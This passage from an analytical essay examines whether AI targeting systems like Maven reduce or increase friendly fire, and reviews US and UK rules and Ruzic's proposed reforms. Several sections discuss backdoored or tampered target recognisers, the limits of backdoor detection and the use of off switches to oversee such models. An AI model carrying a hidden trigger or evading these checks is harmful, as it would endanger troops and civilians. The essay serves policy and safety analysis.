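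Lessons from Minab may not have reached the commanders who were still launching strikes. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had given only a handful of officers access to the inquiry's interviews, which those commanders could have used, and that the usual full intelligence review had not begun by early July. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that review and took longer because the failures went back years.

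### The case that AI will reduce friendly fire

The argument that AI will prevent friendly fire is strongest where someone already had the information that would have stopped an attack. Controllers in the Kandahar tower knew that Canadians were on the range at Tarnak Farm, the AWACS was receiving IFF replies from the Black Hawks, and the lead Super Hornet had checked in with its carrier. Software that gave the shooter this information within seconds would address poor coordination, the largest cause of friendly fire in the Army's breakdown of earlier wars. Maven is meant to bring such information together. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and the system can show friendly forces and targets on the same map.

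Evidence for this benefit is indirect. In Bryant and Smith's experiments, a map helped people when it was current but misled them when it was delayed. A picture assembled from 179 sources could have the same weakness, and a user might struggle to notice that one source was delayed or had stopped updating.

The claim that AI recognises targets better than people has less support. Pentagon figures from 2024, which Livingstone cites, put Maven's accuracy at about 60 per cent, falling below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures are old by AI standards, and CSIS reports that Maven has improved dramatically since its early exercises. Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure for friendly fire, and the public figures do not show how often Maven mistakes friendly forces for the enemy.

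Software also does not get tired, and fatigue probably contributes to some mistakes. But the people who check it still get tired, which may make them more confident that its false alarms are real.

AI could increase the number of mistaken strikes even if it improves accuracy. Suppose it halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target and lets a force strike ten times as many targets. The force would then make five times as many mistakes. But if the force would have struck the same targets anyway, only more slowly, the number of mistakes would halve. CSIS's tenfold figure suggests that AI adds many strikes, at least in the opening days of a war.

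Cutting staff may also remove checks that used to work. People outside the crew about to fire, such as the Raytheon technician in 2003 and the officers on the Sides, noticed several of the errors that were caught or nearly caught. Twenty people are less likely than 2,000 to include someone who knows that a base has become a school or that an allied convoy has taken a different road. The larger staff may not have been an efficient safeguard, but a force that cuts it should replace the knowledge those people brought.

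Armed forces do not seem to have published a trial comparing friendly-fire rates with and without these AI systems. Such a trial would need to test two uses of AI separately. Using AI to share friendly positions gives a shooter a reason to hold fire, and a backdoored recogniser could not easily cancel that warning if the positions came from another source. Using AI to produce targets faster mainly gives the shooter more chances to be wrong.

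### What the rules require

The errors that people caught suggest asking whether a rule on AI targeting requires evidence of identity from outside the classifier, leaves time to check, requires tests for backdoors, and gives someone the authority to switch the system off.

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test them under realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, test them again after software changes, and protect them against tampering. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or get operator input. Operators must have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. The update the White House ordered in June 2026 could change any of these requirements.

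The directive has two gaps. It normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, but it exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against fast or massed attacks from this approval. Patriot and the Gettysburg's Aegis system do this kind of work. The directive also doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons. Maven probably falls outside it because it recommends targets for people to strike with other equipment, though a false label from Maven could be just as deadly.

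Testing rules also depend on having people to do the tests. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support, arguing that this would remove redundant work and save more than $300 million a year. The armed services' own test agencies can take over some of the work, but they belong to the services that want the weapons. By law, a major weapon needs a DOT&E report before it goes into full-rate production, but an unfavourable report does not block production. Even before the cuts, the Army had not carried out all of DOT&E's recommendations on Patriot.

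The UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It covers all defence AI, from office software to weapons, and mainly assigns responsibility. Defence organisations must name a senior officer responsible for AI, assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, and refer the riskiest projects to a higher level. Because the directive is so broad, it does not set firing rules, and each project decides what evidence a crew needs and how long the crew has to look at it.

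| | Evidence of identity from another source | Time to check | Tests for backdoors | Authority to switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 text | Not required | No minimum, but a weapon must stop or ask outside its set limits | Realistic testing and protection against tampering, with no specific test | Operators need clear procedures for switching functions off |
| Pentagon's operational test office | Can test whether it works | Can test crews at realistic speed | Possible, with about half the former staff | None; the office only reports |
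| JSP 936 | Left to each project | Left to each project | General duties on security and reliability | Requires defined means of human control |

International rules do not yet answer any of the four questions. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The drafters are more likely to agree on a general rule about human control than on one about the source of a label, because a binding requirement for separate evidence of identity would affect air-defence systems that many countries already own.

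Of the four safeguards, the off switch is the best covered and evidence from another source is the least, although the record suggests that such evidence prevents more errors. Rules of engagement can require such evidence, as they did for allied fighter pilots in 1991, but armed forces keep their current rules secret. ProPublica reported, mostly citing unnamed personnel, that the Pentagon had dismantled its programme for reducing civilian harm and lowered the level of command that can approve lethal force. If so, a stricter written directive might not make much difference.

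### Proposed reforms and the cost of delay

In Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), the defence analyst Branko Ruzic argues that armed forces should treat biased targeting software as a danger to their own troops. Ruzic starts from the loss of the Tornado and warns that a similar fault today would affect every unit running the same model. The article focuses mainly on gaps in training data, such as allied soldiers driving Soviet-made tanks, but also mentions deliberate tampering.

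Ruzic first proposes teams that attack a model before it is fielded and have the power to block it. At present a programme manager can read such a team's findings, accept the risk and proceed. A veto would prevent that, and would be especially useful against predictable errors like the one involving the allied tank. It would be less useful against a backdoor, because the team would have to guess the trigger, and even the better detectors in laboratory contests missed many tampered models.

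Ruzic also wants systems to pass tests with allied and captured vehicles, spoofed sensors and lost communications before they leave controlled testing. Including allied vehicles would make up for the lack of friendly vehicles in the MSTAR dataset. Ruzic accepts that the tests would be expensive. Armies would also have to collect new pictures whenever allies changed their equipment.

The proposed contract terms would do more against tampering. Suppliers would have to document where their training data came from, measure how well a model withstands attack, and log sensor and model inputs in a form nobody can alter. Ruzic notes that these measures are already in the Pentagon's AI strategy, but contracts do not enforce them. A dishonest supplier could falsify the documentation without being exposed by it. The logs could still help, particularly if the armed forces kept them instead of the supplier.

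Ruzic proposes deciding in advance who may switch off a model that behaves erratically and how units then carry on by hand. This could limit the damage from a trigger that appeared at many sites, provided that crews noticed the first wrong label and could warn everyone else in time. Crews would also need to practise working without the model. The commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus proposes a similar measure for civilian harm, requiring a pause and an independent audit after a grave incident. At Minab, such a rule would have come too late to protect the school but might have exposed other outdated entries in the database.

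Testing AI targeting systems saves lives, which justifies some delay even when testing does not save time. Program managers will object that safeguards slow them down while an enemy speeds up. Ruzic answers that a few weeks of testing takes less time than a friendly-fire incident, which could stop operations for months. But if testing takes six weeks and an incident would halt operations for 26, testing saves time on average only if it lowers the chance of an incident by more than 23 percentage points. Few commanders would accept a weapon with a risk that high, so saving lives is a better reason for testing than saving time.

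Ruzic's answer also covers only delay before fielding, and delay before each shot is the harder objection. When the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its approval in 2003, friendly aircraft were safe from them, but the crews could not fire at any ballistic missile that arrived before approval did. The episode also supports Ruzic, since the shootdowns had led to the sort of halt that Ruzic warns about.

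A narrower order might have avoided part of this trade-off. The Air Force could have let crews fire on their own authority at ballistic missiles, whose speed and height make them hard to confuse with aircraft, and required outside confirmation for anything that might be an aircraft. That rule would probably have saved the Tornado if it had been in force from the start of the war, but not the F/A-18, because the false track in that case was for a ballistic missile.
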